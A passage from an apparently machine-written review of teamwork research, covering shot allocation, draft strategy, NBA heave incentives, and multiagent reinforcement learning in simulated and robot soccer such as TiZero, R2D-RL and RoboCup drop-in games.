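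Sandholtz and colleagues then ranked the five players in each lineup twice at every location, by estimated shooting percentage and by how often they shot. They counted mismatches between the two rankings as inefficient, such as when the third-best shooter from a corner took the most shots there. Lineups with more mismatches tended to score less.

This is the best evidence here that real teams share shots imperfectly, but it is only a correlation. The rankings use average success, so they may penalise a lineup for giving fewer shots to a player whose success would drop quickly with more. The model also assumes that each player shoots equally well in any lineup, and it ignores how closely defenders guarded each shot. A star who draws two defenders makes teammates look like better shooters than they are, so the method might recommend giving them the star's shots.

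### Drafts

Clubs compete for players as well as for wins. In a draft, a club that knows which players its rivals want can often do better than if it always picked its favourite.

Suppose two clubs alternate picks from players A, B, C and D, with the first club starting. Each club knows how much the other values every player:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first club | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
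| Value to the second club | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If both clubs always pick the remaining player they value most, the first club takes A, the second B, the first C and the second D. Each gets players worth 6 in total. But the second club hardly wants A, so the first club can safely take B first and leave A for its next pick. The second club then takes C, the first takes A, and the second gets D. The first club ends up with players worth 7 and the second with players worth 5, as in the four-item example in EconPort's *Team Draft*.

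Brams and Straffin showed in 1979 that this kind of strategy can backfire when more clubs take part. Austin (2015), in *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports*, notes that Brams and Straffin connected drafts to the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each follow their own interest and both end up worse off. In the following example, three clubs choose from six players in two rounds, always in the same order. A club values its favourite at 6, its second choice at 5, and so on down to 1.

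| Club | Order of preference | Honest picks | Strategic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | P, Q, R, S, T, U | P, Q (worth 11) | R, P (worth 10) |
| Second | T, U, Q, P, S, R | T, U (worth 11) | T, Q (worth 10) |
| Third | R, U, T, S, P, Q | R, S (worth 9) | U, S (worth 8) |

All three clubs would prefer the honest result, but choices that are sensible given what the others will do leave every club worse off. After the others have taken P and T, the third club can take U and still get R in the next round, because neither rival wants R as much as the other players left. The second club would then lose U. Foreseeing this, it would take Q in the first round and T in the second, leaving the first club with P and S, worth only 9. The first club therefore does better by taking R first, because P will still be available later.

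Real clubs do not know one another's rankings this precisely, and they can trade picks. The example proves that strategic drafting can hurt everyone, but not that it does in any actual league.

Several North American leagues let the weakest clubs pick first in the draft, to help them recover. *The Evolution of Draft Lotteries in Professional Sports* explains that this may tempt a club with a poor record not to try hard in its last few games. The NBA has used a lottery since 1985 to reduce this temptation. At first every club outside the playoffs had an equal chance, but the league later weighted the lottery heavily toward the weakest, which restored some of the reward for losing. If one team would benefit from a defeat, the match is no longer a pure conflict, because both sides may prefer the same result.

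### Salary caps

A salary cap makes a player's price as important as their ability. The club's problem is to choose the group *S* with the highest value *v*(*S*) whose salaries add up to no more than the cap. Suppose a club has 100 units to spend on two forwards:

| Forward | Goals added | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 65 |
| B | 8 | 50 |
| C | 7 | 45 |
| D | 4 | 35 |

The club cannot afford A with B or C. It could sign A and D for 14 goals, but B and C would bring 15 goals for 95 units, so the best pair it can afford leaves out A, the best player. If A and D played well enough together to add another two goals, they would be the better pair. The club therefore needs to know how players combine before it can tell whether a salary is good value.

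Radke and Orchard mention other constraints on clubs, including limits on contract length and on one player's share of the cap. Some leagues instead charge a luxury tax on high spending. They cite evidence that salaries broadly follow performance, so a club that tries to sign all the best players is likely to run out of money. A cap also puts teammates in competition, because money paid to one is unavailable to the others.

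### Are the players' interests mixed enough?

The usual model of a match gives every member of a team the same reward, which seems to make it a poor testbed for studying bargaining or trust. Teammates want to win together and opponents want each other to lose, so nobody seems to have a reason to negotiate, break a promise or risk being exploited. Penalty research cannot solve this problem, because kickers and goalkeepers have nothing to bargain about.

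Real players have interests of their own. A forward who passes to a better-placed teammate may help the team but lose a place in the lineup to that teammate. Pay can also set a player's interests against the team's, as with the striker's goal bonus. Berri, Brook and Schmidt, in *Does One Simply Need to Score to Score?*, review evidence that NBA players can earn far more by concentrating on scoring. If a club pays for points, a star has a reason to take a larger share of the shots than is best for the team in Skinner's model, even if everyone on the team understands the mathematics.

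The clearest test is the heave, a very long shot as a quarter runs out. A heave can only help the team, because the opponents have no time left to respond, but a miss used to lower the player's shooting percentage. Some contracts include bonuses for that percentage (CBS Sports, *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change*, 2025). For the 2025–26 season, the NBA changed its statistics so that missed heaves in the first three quarters no longer count against the player (AP, *NBA revises 'heave rule' stats for deep end-of-quarter shots*).

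Kemper and Liptack compared players' decisions before and after the rule change, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026). Players attempted a heave on 58% of opportunities before the change and 94% after it. Before the change, the most reluctant were efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract, who had the most to lose from a lower percentage. Kemper and Liptack used the fourth quarter, where the old rule still applied, as a comparison, so a general change in attitudes toward long shots is unlikely to explain the rise. The Toronto forward Ochai Agbaji described a similar conflict when ALLCITY Network asked him about the rule, saying, "Everyone has individual goals for themselves."

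This is strong evidence that teammates' interests can diverge during a match and that players act on the difference. But a player decides alone whether to heave, and does not have to predict a teammate's actions or rely on a promise. The study therefore does not test bargaining or trust, though it supports the claim that sport contains mixed motives.

There is less evidence for the rest of the reply. The draft examples are theoretical, and the NBA's lottery shows only that the league took deliberate losing seriously enough to change its rules. None of these studies tests whether players avoid helping a teammate who might replace them. To study trust, researchers could check whether players who give up shots for a teammate receive more passes from that teammate in later matches. They would also have to rule out that the coach had told both players to pass more.

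Bargaining is harder to study because clubs and players negotiate in private. A signed contract records what they agreed to, but not the offers they rejected or what each side would have accepted. Researchers have detailed camera data on matches, where teammates' interests mostly agree, but no comparable record of negotiations, where interests conflict most.

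## Experiments with simulated and robot teams

Simulated teams can provide far more trials than real matches. In the earlier example, seven matches were too few to detect the effect of a decoy run that raised the chance of completing the next pass from 50% to 60%. A researcher with a simulator could play the same situation 1,000 times with the run and 1,000 times without it. This would reduce the standard error to about 2 percentage points. Because nothing else changed, the researcher would also know that the run caused the difference.

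The result would apply only to those simulated players, who may respond to a run quite differently from people. Experiments with physical robots allow far fewer trials, but they include problems that many simulators leave out, such as falling over or failing to see the ball. *Simulation leagues* (2014) points out that simulated results are also easier for other researchers to replicate and extend, because they do not depend on particular hardware.

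### From a grid to a full pitch

Littman's 1994 grid game had one player on each side, so it could not include teamwork. RoboCup, which began in 1997, has leagues for whole teams of both physical and simulated robots. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes RoboCup's two-dimensional simulator, in which eleven separate programs play on each side. The pitch measures 105 by 68 metres, and a match lasts 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second. Players choose actions such as dashing, turning and kicking. They don't have to control legs or interpret camera images, so their programmers can concentrate on coordination and strategy.

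Because full matches are long and goals are rare, researchers have created smaller tasks from the 2D game (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *R2D-RL*). In keepaway, a few players try to keep possession and must decide when to hold the ball, when to pass and how to make space. Half field offense adds shooting, with attackers trying to score in one half of the pitch.

Google Research Football later became the most popular simulator for multiagent reinforcement learning in soccer. Its matches look like a commercial football video game, and researchers can train agents in short drills or full eleven-against-eleven matches.

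### What agents observe, do and earn

Google Research Football can supply an agent with an image of the match, a simplified map or a list of 115 numbers. The list includes the players' positions and directions of movement, the ball, which side has possession, and the mode of play. Unlike a human player, an agent that receives this list does not have to look around.

At each step, an agent chooses one of 19 actions. It can move in one of eight directions, pass in several ways, shoot, sprint, dribble or slide into a tackle. The simulator computes the body's movement and adds some randomness, so the same shot from the same position may go in one time and miss the next.

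The basic reward is +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Researchers can add a checkpoint reward of 0.1 for the first time a player has the ball in each of ten areas of the opponents' half. In the version that *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the maximum reward for an attack is therefore 2, half of it for moving the ball forward.

That work trains agents on a drill in which one attacker faces five defenders and a goalkeeper for up to 200 steps. *SLICR*, from November 2026, uses versions of the same drill. The learning agent controls only the attacker with the ball, so the drill can test how well an attacker adapts to defenders but not how well teammates cooperate. Good results in Google Research Football therefore do not necessarily show good teamwork.

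### Training a whole team

When agents learn together, the best behavior for each can change as the others learn. If the winger learns to cross early, the striker has to learn a different run, which may make the early cross a worse choice. Centralized training with decentralized execution reduces this problem by giving the learning program more information than the players will have in matches. During training, a network called the critic receives the state of the whole game and estimates how much reward the team will collect from there. If the team does better than the estimate, training makes the players' recent actions more likely. In matches, the players act without the critic, each using only its own observations.

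TiZero (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system to learn to play full eleven-a-side matches this way. It was trained without recordings of other players. A single network controls all ten outfield players and takes each player's number as an input so that they can behave differently. Simple rules control the goalkeeper.

After each batch of play, TiZero compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio

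*r* = Π π_new(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ)

where *o*ᵢ is what player *i* has observed so far, *a*ᵢ is the action it took, and Π multiplies the ratios for all ten players. If *A* is how much better than expected the team did, training maximises the average of

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where clip keeps *r* within a small distance *ε* of 1. This stops the policy from changing too much at once. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and each player becomes 3% more likely to repeat a successful action. The ratio for the team is 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34, which is over the limit. An older method that limits each player separately would allow all ten changes, even though together they change the team's play considerably.

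The shared value of *A* does not solve credit assignment. If the striker's run leads to a goal while the left-back wanders aimlessly, training reinforces both. It becomes clear only over many matches that goals follow the run more often than the wandering.

Untrained agents almost never score in a full match, so Lin and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of ten increasingly difficult levels. In the easiest, play starts close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents are slow and tire quickly. The agents move up when they win often enough, and at each new level they play against the version of themselves from the level below.

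After the curriculum, the agents train by self-play, against copies of themselves. Playing only the latest copy can make training cycle between styles of play, because one style may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. TiZero therefore alternates between two phases. In one, it plays the latest saved version 80% of the time and older versions otherwise. In the other, it chooses from all saved versions but favors those it struggles to beat, weighting each by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is its probability of beating that version. For example, if there were three saved versions that it beat 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of matches.

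### TiZero's results

Lin and colleagues compared TiZero with several earlier systems. WeKick won a 2020 contest with more than 1,000 entrants, who had to control only one player at a time while the simulator's own AI moved the others. TiKick controls all ten outfield players but learned from games that WeKick had played. The averages are per match:

| | TiZero | TiKick | WeKick | Built-in AI, hard |
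|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 85.0% | 54.3% | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| Goals | 3.42 | 1.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Passes | 19.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Passes completed | 73% | 65% | 53% | 66% |
| Assists | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

TiZero was clearly the strongest. It also led a public ranking in October 2022, winning 95.8% of its matches against a different set of opponents.

Lin and colleagues treat the passes and assists as evidence of teamwork, but the reward paid for some of this directly. Besides goals, TiZero's players earned

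- 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal;
- 0.0001 for every step in which their team had the ball;
- −0.001 when teammates bunched together;
- −0.001 when a player left the playing area.

Training directly rewarded assists, which are passes before a goal. TiZero also had more assists partly because it scored more goals. It had 0.38 assists per goal, the same as the built-in AI, which lost most of its matches. The built-in AI also passed more often than TiKick, so frequent passing alone does not win matches.

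It is also hard to tell which part of TiZero's training mattered most. Lin and colleagues tested the joint update in a cooking game and a simple world of moving particles, and the self-play scheme in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Both did well, but Lin and colleagues did not test them separately in soccer because that would have meant repeating weeks of very expensive training.

TiZero's training probably took 45 days. Lin and colleagues say about 40 days in their introduction, but 45 in their account of the experiments, and their chart of TiZero's progress also covers 45 days. The training used 800 CPUs and two A100 graphics processors. Samvelyan (2024) also gives 45 days in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

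### Has anything surpassed it?

No later system seems to have beaten TiZero in direct matches. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) reports a win rate of over 94% in full matches, but its opponents were TiKick and the built-in AI, and TiZero beat the same kinds of opponents. Results against TiKick cannot show which of the two newer systems is better, because one style of football can beat a second, and the second a third, while the third beats the first.

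Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues still call TiZero state of the art in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025), which they presented in August 2026. Most of them work for the video game company Electronic Arts, which cannot wait 40 days for each version of an opponent to train. They added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to try to speed up training, and trained their version and their own copy of TiZero for about a week each.

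They report that their version needed 13.3% less time per stage of training, the average of a 4.8% reduction in the curriculum and a 21.8% reduction in the first phase of self-play. But every run of the original method completed that phase at least once, while only about half the runs of the new version did, so the comparison may be skewed towards runs that happened to go well. They also report more accurate shooting, but their agents took only about one shot every nine matches. The runs lasted a week and were not meant to match TiZero's final strength.

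*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) judged five-a-side matches against the built-in AI "largely addressed" but found eleven-a-side matches still challenging. The algorithms it compared in full matches learned similar policies, which suggests that the rewards and opponents may affect how a team plays more than the choice of algorithm does.

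### Simulated humanoids

In Google Research Football, the simulator carries out a pass once an agent chooses to make one. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), each agent instead has to run, balance and kick by moving the 56 controllable joints of a human-like body. Matches are two against two and last 45 seconds in training. The ball bounces back off the edges of the pitch, and there are no fouls.

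Liu and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained the players in three stages:

1. A network learned to move like a person by imitating about 1 hour 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings.
2. Agents practised four drills alone: following a target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target.
3. A population of 16 agents played matches against one another, with training that nudged them toward the skills from the drills.

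The last stage took six weeks and 80 billion steps. The agents received rewards for scoring goals, moving toward the ball, and sending the ball toward the opponents' goal. Unlike TiZero's agents, they received no reward for passing or spreading out, so any teamwork had to develop because it helped them earn the other rewards.

To measure division of labour, Liu and colleagues calculated how often exactly one player on a team was within 2 metres of the ball. This frequency fell during the first day of training as both players learned to chase the ball, then rose to above 0.85 by the end. They defined a pass as two consecutive touches by different teammates. By the end of training, 6% of all touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres.

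Neither measure proves that the players considered each other's plans. A player could achieve good division of labour just by staying away from the ball whenever the teammate is closer to it. A player who always kicks toward the goal will make some passes by accident, because a teammate is often in front.

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues moved one object to a random place and measured how much a player's choice of action changed. After five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much. The players had therefore come to pay far more attention to their teammates, though perhaps only to avoid running into them.

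The other test was a five-second situation built to reward passing. One player started deep in its own half with the ball, two defenders stood in the centre, and the teammate waited on the left or the right wing. The researchers chose the wing at random, so they could tell whether the teammate's position affected the kick. The player sent the ball forward on the teammate's side less than half the time early in training and about 60% of the time after training. After training, the players' estimates of the chance of scoring also rose when the ball travelled toward the teammate.

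This is better evidence than a count of passes because the researchers varied one thing and watched the response. But the effect is modest, since two players who fully understood the situation would presumably have used the free wing much more often than 60% of the time.

### R2D-RL

The RoboCup 2D simulator is harder to set up for learning because it was built for competitions in which the match continues even if a player's command arrives late. In June 2026, Qin and colleagues released R2D-RL, which makes the simulator wait for every learning agent at each step. It also includes standard tasks, from a single attacker in front of an empty goal to full matches.

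Agents can choose from two sets of actions. The low-level set consists of turning, dashing, kicking and catching, and the agent supplies the angle or power. The high-level set contains actions such as shooting, dribbling, intercepting and three kinds of pass. Code from HELIOS, a team that has won the 2D league several times, carries out these actions. When an agent chooses a pass, the HELIOS code picks the receiver and the target.

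R2D-RL also offers an action mask that removes choices that make no sense at the moment, such as a shot by a player without the ball. With the high-level actions, R2D-RL can also force a player to shoot whenever the HELIOS code classifies a shot as possible.

The other kind of help is a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress toward a goal. Qin and colleagues divide the pitch into a grid and give each cell an expected possession value between 0.0041 and 0.5714. When the team moves the ball to a better cell than any it has reached in that attempt, it earns twice the improvement. For example, moving from a cell worth 0.05 to one worth 0.15 earns 0.2. When the team scores, it also receives the rest of the shaping reward, up to the maximum. A successful attack from a poor position can therefore earn up to about 1.13 in shaping rewards, slightly more than the +1 for the goal itself.

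Qin and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on five attacking tasks, training each one three times from different random starting points. MAPPO uses a central critic, as TiZero does. QMIX combines the players' separate value estimates into one for the team. Both used the high-level actions. ParaDQN used the low-level ones and had no central information. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a goal, averaged over the three runs:

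| Task | Best result | Best result without shaping or masks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Goal (one attacker, no opponent) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocked Shot (one attacker, one opponent) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Support Option (several attackers) | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Passing Lane (several attackers) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Compact Defense (several attackers) | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A single attacker could learn from goals alone, but groups of attackers could not. When three algorithms were each tried on three group tasks without either kind of help, the goal rate was 0.00 in eight of the nine combinations and 0.01 in the other. One likely reason is that untrained groups rarely score by chance, so they have almost nothing to learn from.

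Against the compact defence, MAPPO scored on 32% of attempts with both masks and shaping, 8% with masks only and none with shaping only. The other algorithms scored on at most 1%. Masks did not always help. In Blocked Shot, MAPPO scored on 86% of attempts with neither masks nor shaping, but only 69% with masks alone. The rule that forces a shot may have made it shoot too early.

In full matches, the agents controlled all eleven players against a team run by the HELIOS code. After 30 million steps of training, in matches half the usual length, MAPPO lost by 10.61 goals on average, QMIX by 19.00 and ParaDQN by 25.90. MAPPO's players sometimes won the ball back, passed and moved forward. But players far from the ball often kept running in one direction, and the team had no coherent shape.

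### Why a ten-goal defeat is not a limit

These results show what three standard algorithms can learn in a short training run. Thirty million steps amount to only 10,000 matches of 3,000 steps each. Qin and colleagues' simulator can generate more than that in a day on 32 processor threads, not counting learning time. Although the steps are not equivalent, Liu and colleagues trained their humanoids for about 2,700 times as many.

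The agents also trained without a curriculum or self-play. They began untrained and, from the first match, faced a full-strength opponent that experts had spent years programming. TiZero would probably have lost heavily too if its training had stopped after a day.

Qin and colleagues say they ran the experiments to check that R2D-RL works as a benchmark, and they expect longer training, curricula, self-play or demonstrations to improve the results. The comparison between tasks is more informative than the score in full matches. With the same algorithm and the same amount of training, results got worse as the attackers had to rely more on one another, as one would expect if coordination is a large part of the difficulty. But the harder tasks also have more defenders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination.

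### What winning proves

A team can win for reasons that have little to do with coordination, such as skill that comes from built-in behaviours. When a learning agent in R2D-RL selects a pass and the HELIOS code finds a free teammate, the pass succeeds partly because of how HELIOS was programmed. Researchers could measure this effect by testing a program that chooses at random among the actions the mask allows, and attributing only the improvement over that program to learning.

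Shared parameters are another reason for caution. All of TiZero's outfield players use one network, and each of Liu and colleagues' teams consisted of two copies of the same agent. Such players can develop arbitrary conventions, such as which of two attackers runs to the near post. If players from two separately trained teams with opposite conventions were put on the same side, both could run to the same post. The original teams' win rates would not reveal this problem.

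Fixed opponents cause a similar problem, since agents that always face the same team can learn to exploit its weaknesses. TiZero trained against many versions of itself, but these all came from the same training run. Samvelyan describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which such a system plays badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts situations by the cell the ball is in. It then moves the players slightly and keeps the situations in which other policies would do much better than TiZero.

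The search found many such positions. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), the paper that introduced MADRID, reports that TiZero's players often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, even though Lin and colleagues had included offside flags in the players' observations. TiZero's players also scored own goals under no pressure and shot from narrow angles. The other policies often counterattacked and scored from the same positions. Some of these positions may rarely occur in a normal match, so TiZero could have these faults and still win most of its games. But a team that understood why its usual passes work would be less likely to fail from unusual starting positions.

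### Drop-in games

RoboCup has used drop-in games to test ad hoc teamwork, the ability to coordinate with unfamiliar teammates. In these games, each team consists of robots or simulated players from different laboratories.

MacAlpine and colleagues helped to organise the first such contests in three RoboCup leagues in 2013. In the 2D simulation league, three laboratories supplied two players each to a team, and a standard goalkeeper completed it. A laboratory's score was the average goal difference of the teams its players belonged to. There was time for only seven games during the competition, so MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the contest 4,200 times, using every combination of the nine laboratories' players. Four of the nine did as follows:

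| Laboratory's team | Rank in normal matches | Drop-in rank, 7 games | Drop-in rank, 4,200 games | Average goal difference, 4,200 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WrightEagle | 1 | 7 | 9 | −6.2 |
| AUTMasterminds | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1.7 |
| FCPerspolis | 5 | 1 | 1 | +3.0 |
| UT Austin Villa | 8 | 5 | 4 | +1.7 |

WrightEagle had won the main competition but came last with unfamiliar teammates. The reason is unclear because the organisers did not collect descriptions of the laboratories' strategies. WrightEagle's players may have depended on conventions that only other WrightEagle players followed. AUTMasterminds went from last place to third in the replays, which shows that a ranking based on seven games can be misleading.

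The organisers also entered their own team, UT Austin Villa, and could change one part of its strategy at a time. In 2D, its players normally chose roles according to where their teammates were. When MacAlpine and colleagues gave them fixed roles instead, the average goal difference fell from 1.66 to 1.47. This drop of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance, although they present it as a benefit of adapting to teammates.

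A clearer result came from the 3D league, where simulated humanoids have to walk and kick. Over 630 games, UT Austin Villa's normal player averaged a goal difference of 0.78. A version that dribbled but never kicked, and so never passed, averaged 1.37. MacAlpine and colleagues suggest that their player was more skilful than most of its teammates, so giving them the ball usually made things worse. Because the best way to help an unfamiliar team may be to pass less, goal difference is an imperfect measure of cooperation, even in a contest designed to test cooperation.

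### Physical robots with unfamiliar teammates

The Standard Platform League held the same contest with physical robots. Every team in this league must use the NAO, a humanoid robot less than 60 centimetres tall. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) reports on the contests from 2013 to 2015. Robots played five a side, and in 2014 and 2015 all ten usually came from different laboratories.

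Each robot played only about six to eight games a year, too few for goal difference alone to be reliable. Human judges therefore also scored how well each robot worked with its teammates, and the organisers told them to ignore individual skill. Robots sent one another standard messages with their position, the ball's position and what they intended to do. Some robots were wrong about where they were, so their messages misled teammates that relied on them. The team B-Human dealt with this by checking teammates' reports about the ball against what its own robot could see.

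Success in normal matches only weakly predicted success in drop-in games. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. UNSW Australia won the main competition in 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in games. Taiwan's NTU RoboPAL came fifth with a robot that ignored all messages and simply looked for the ball and kicked it.

The correlations were stronger for the simulated humanoids. *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* reports values of 0.58, 0.79 and 0.73 for the 3D league in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The simulated rankings come from hundreds of games, so luck, which weakens correlations, affects them much less. Part of the gap between the physical and simulated results is therefore probably noise. Even so, the physical rankings were not random. B-Human finished first, first and second in the three years, and four of the top five robots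 in 2014 were in the top five again in 2015.

Other leagues also adopted drop-in games. In 2017 RoboCup added them to its league for teen-sized humanoids, where normal matches were three a side. *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) reports that the German team NimbRo won both the tournament and the drop-in games. A team with much better robots could win both without being especially good at cooperating with unfamiliar teammates.

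In 2014 and 2015, the Standard Platform League also formed an all-star team from the five best drop-in robots and had it play the winner of the main competition. In 2014 the all-stars lost 4–2, which Genter and colleagues considered impressive because the winners had conceded only one goal in their seven earlier matches. In 2015 they lost 5–0. Several all-stars went for the ball at the same time, and none consistently defended or attacked away from it.

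Genter and colleagues suggest that the all-star robots had been programmed to guard against unreliable teammates and could not adapt when their teammates were good. If so, the drop-in games had selected robots partly for coping well with weak teammates. A robot's score in such a contest depends on which other robots enter, and a robot that does well by not passing to poor teammates may do badly with good ones, when it should pass.

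## How simulated teams compare with professional ones

We can learn about human teamwork from experiments on simulated teams only if those teams play like human ones in the ways that matter, and few researchers have checked whether they do. Simulated teams resemble professional ones on some passing statistics. There is less evidence on how simulated players move without the ball, and it suggests a weaker resemblance.

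### Fifteen agents and five professional matches

Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021), in *How does AI play football?*, compared trained agents with professional players. They trained agents in Google Research Football against the simulator's easy, medium and hard built-in opponents. They saved a copy of each agent at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training, which gave them 15 checkpoints of varying skill. Every checkpoint played every other one 50 times, for a total of 5,250 matches.

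The checkpoints were rated with TrueSkill, which represents each competitor's skill as a bell curve. A win moves the winner's curve up and the loser's down, and both move further if the result was unexpected. The ratings ran from 7.0 to 34.1. The three best checkpoints had all trained against the easy opponent, although training against the hard one lasted twice as long.

The professional data came from five matches in 2019 between Kashima Antlers, FC Tokyo and Yokohama F. Marinos, the top three teams in Japan's J1 League at the time. Simulated and real matches differ in length, which makes raw pass counts hard to compare, so Scott and colleagues drew 500 passes at random from each team, built a passing network from them, and repeated this 50 times.

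### What a passing network measures

In a passing network, each player is a point, and an arrow from player *i* to player *j* is labeled with the number of passes between them, *A*ᵢⱼ. The arrow's length is 1/*A*ᵢⱼ, so frequent partners are close together. The distance *d*ᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest route from *i* to *j*, which may run through other players.

Suppose a goalkeeper passes to a midfielder 10 times, the midfielder passes to a striker 10 times, and the goalkeeper passes straight to the striker twice. The direct route has length 1/2 = 0.5, while the route through the midfielder has length 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so the shortest route goes through the midfielder.

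Scott and colleagues used three measures of a player's place in the network:

- **Closeness** is 1 / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ, summed over teammates. It is high for a player with short routes to everyone else.
- **Betweenness** counts how many of the shortest routes between other players run through this one. In the example, the midfielder lies on the route from goalkeeper to striker.
- **PageRank** is high for players who receive passes from players who themselves have a high PageRank. If *L*ⱼ is the number of passes that player *j* makes, player *i*'s score is *x*ᵢ = *p* Σ (*A*ⱼᵢ / *L*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *q*, with *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 1. It roughly indicates how likely the player is to have the ball after many passes.

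For each team they took the average, the spread (standard deviation) and the extremes of these scores. The table shows how some of the results varied with skill, and whether the best checkpoint was close to the professional teams:

| Measure | Correlation with skill rating | Best checkpoint close to professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 0.77 | Not compared |
| Passes attempted | −0.50 | Not compared |
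| Share of passes completed | 0.62 | Not compared |
| Betweenness, average | 0.72 | Yes |
| Betweenness, spread | 0.65 | Yes |
| Closeness, average | −0.64 | No |
| Closeness, spread | −0.54 | Yes |
| PageRank, spread | 0.58 | No |
| PageRank, lowest | −0.91 | No |

The best checkpoint therefore resembled the professionals on three of the six network measures, as judged by eye from plots of the distributions. The worst checkpoint was far from them on those three. Scott and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn to play in a style similar to real players' without being programmed to.

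The correlations are less secure than they look because the 15 checkpoints come in groups of five from the same training set-ups, so they are not independent. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with skill, whether or not it helps a team win. The lowest PageRank, which had the strongest correlation, probably belongs to the goalkeeper. Scott and colleagues assume that the agent quickly learns to keep the ball away from its own goalkeeper. This was associated with winning in the simulator, but it did not bring the best checkpoint close to the professionals.

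### Balanced passing or dependence on a few players?

Scott and colleagues interpret a large spread of betweenness as a sign of balanced passing that depends less on any single player. López Peña and Touchette (2012), in *A network theory analysis of football strategies*, instead interpret low, evenly distributed scores as a sign of balanced passing, and high scores concentrated on a few players as a sign of dependence on them. Their interpretation fits the definition of betweenness better, since the spread is zero when the same number of routes run through every player.

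López Peña and Touchette calculated the scores for the last 16 teams in the 2010 World Cup. Spain, the champions, had an average betweenness of 1.9% of the maximum, the joint lowest. Paraguay had the highest, 7.5%, and relied heavily on a few players.

In *Exploring Team Passing Networks and Player Movement Dynamics in Youth Association Football* (2017), Gonçalves, Coutinho and colleagues found a similar pattern in an under-17 match between two teams from one Portuguese club. The team with more shots and a higher scoring rate had 41% lower betweenness and 9% higher closeness than its opponents. In an under-15 match, the differences were unclear.

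Better simulated teams showed the reverse, with higher betweenness and lower closeness. The evidence from human teams is limited to two youth matches and one World Cup, and closeness also depends on how often a team passes. The better under-17 team made 44% more passes than its opponents, while better checkpoints tended to attempt fewer. Still, the comparison shows how a simulated team can move closer to professional values for a reason unrelated to good teamwork. The weakest checkpoint presumably had lower betweenness than the professionals, so relying more on a few players would have brought it closer to them.

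### One learner and its rule-following teammates

The main limitation of the comparison is that a single learner controlled each team. It moved one player at a time, the active player, and could switch to any teammate except the goalkeeper. The other players followed fixed rules, running toward the ball when their opponents had it and moving forward with the active player when their own team did.

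In this set-up, a teammate's run follows a fixed rule and the learner can take over the receiver, so the passer does not have to guess what an independent teammate intends. Scott and colleagues therefore describe the players as centrally controlled and leave multiagent learning to future work. Their results show how one program learned to distribute the ball among predictable teammates, but they provide almost no evidence about whether separate agents can learn to coordinate, or whether such agents would do so as people do.

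Passing networks would miss much of this coordination anyway. The striker's decoy run from the first section adds nothing to the striker's arrows, and the network does not record when or where a pass happened. Two teams could have identical networks even if one stretched the defence with constant runs and the other stood still.

Ide and colleagues draw a less optimistic conclusion from the same work, citing it in their 2025 paper as evidence of a "strategic gap" between simulated agents and real players. They suggest that TiZero narrowed the gap by acquiring human-level tactics, but TiZero's wins came against other programs, which does not establish that it plays like people. In their 2026 paper, they say only that policies learned in simulation do not necessarily reflect professionals' decisions.

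### What the 3,000 simulated games can show

The dataset that Radke and Tilbury released in 2025 makes simulated play look much more like professional data. It contains 3,000 games of 3,000 steps each, with a row for every player and the ball at each step, or about 207 million rows in total. Each row gives identity, team, role, position and velocity, as in real tracking files. Radke and Tilbury also wrote code that finds passes, shots, interceptions and stints in the raw positions.

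They used the data for a pitch-control model and the xG model described earlier. In the xG model, the chance of scoring falls steadily as shots come from farther away and wider angles, which they note is consistent with work on real soccer.

This agreement is very weak evidence about teamwork, because the goal looks smaller from farther away. From 10 metres straight in front, the posts are about 40 degrees apart, and from 30 metres about 14 degrees. Longer shots would be less likely to go in even if the other 19 outfield players wandered at random.

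The form of the model also guarantees part of the result, because the predicted probability in a logistic regression with a single term for distance can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as distance increases. The data determined that it fell and how fast, but the model could not have revealed an unusual pattern at middle distances. The definition of a shot may have strengthened the effect too. The code counts any forward ball that scores, goes out over the opponents' goal line or reaches their goalkeeper, so some overhit passes from far away probably count as missed shots.

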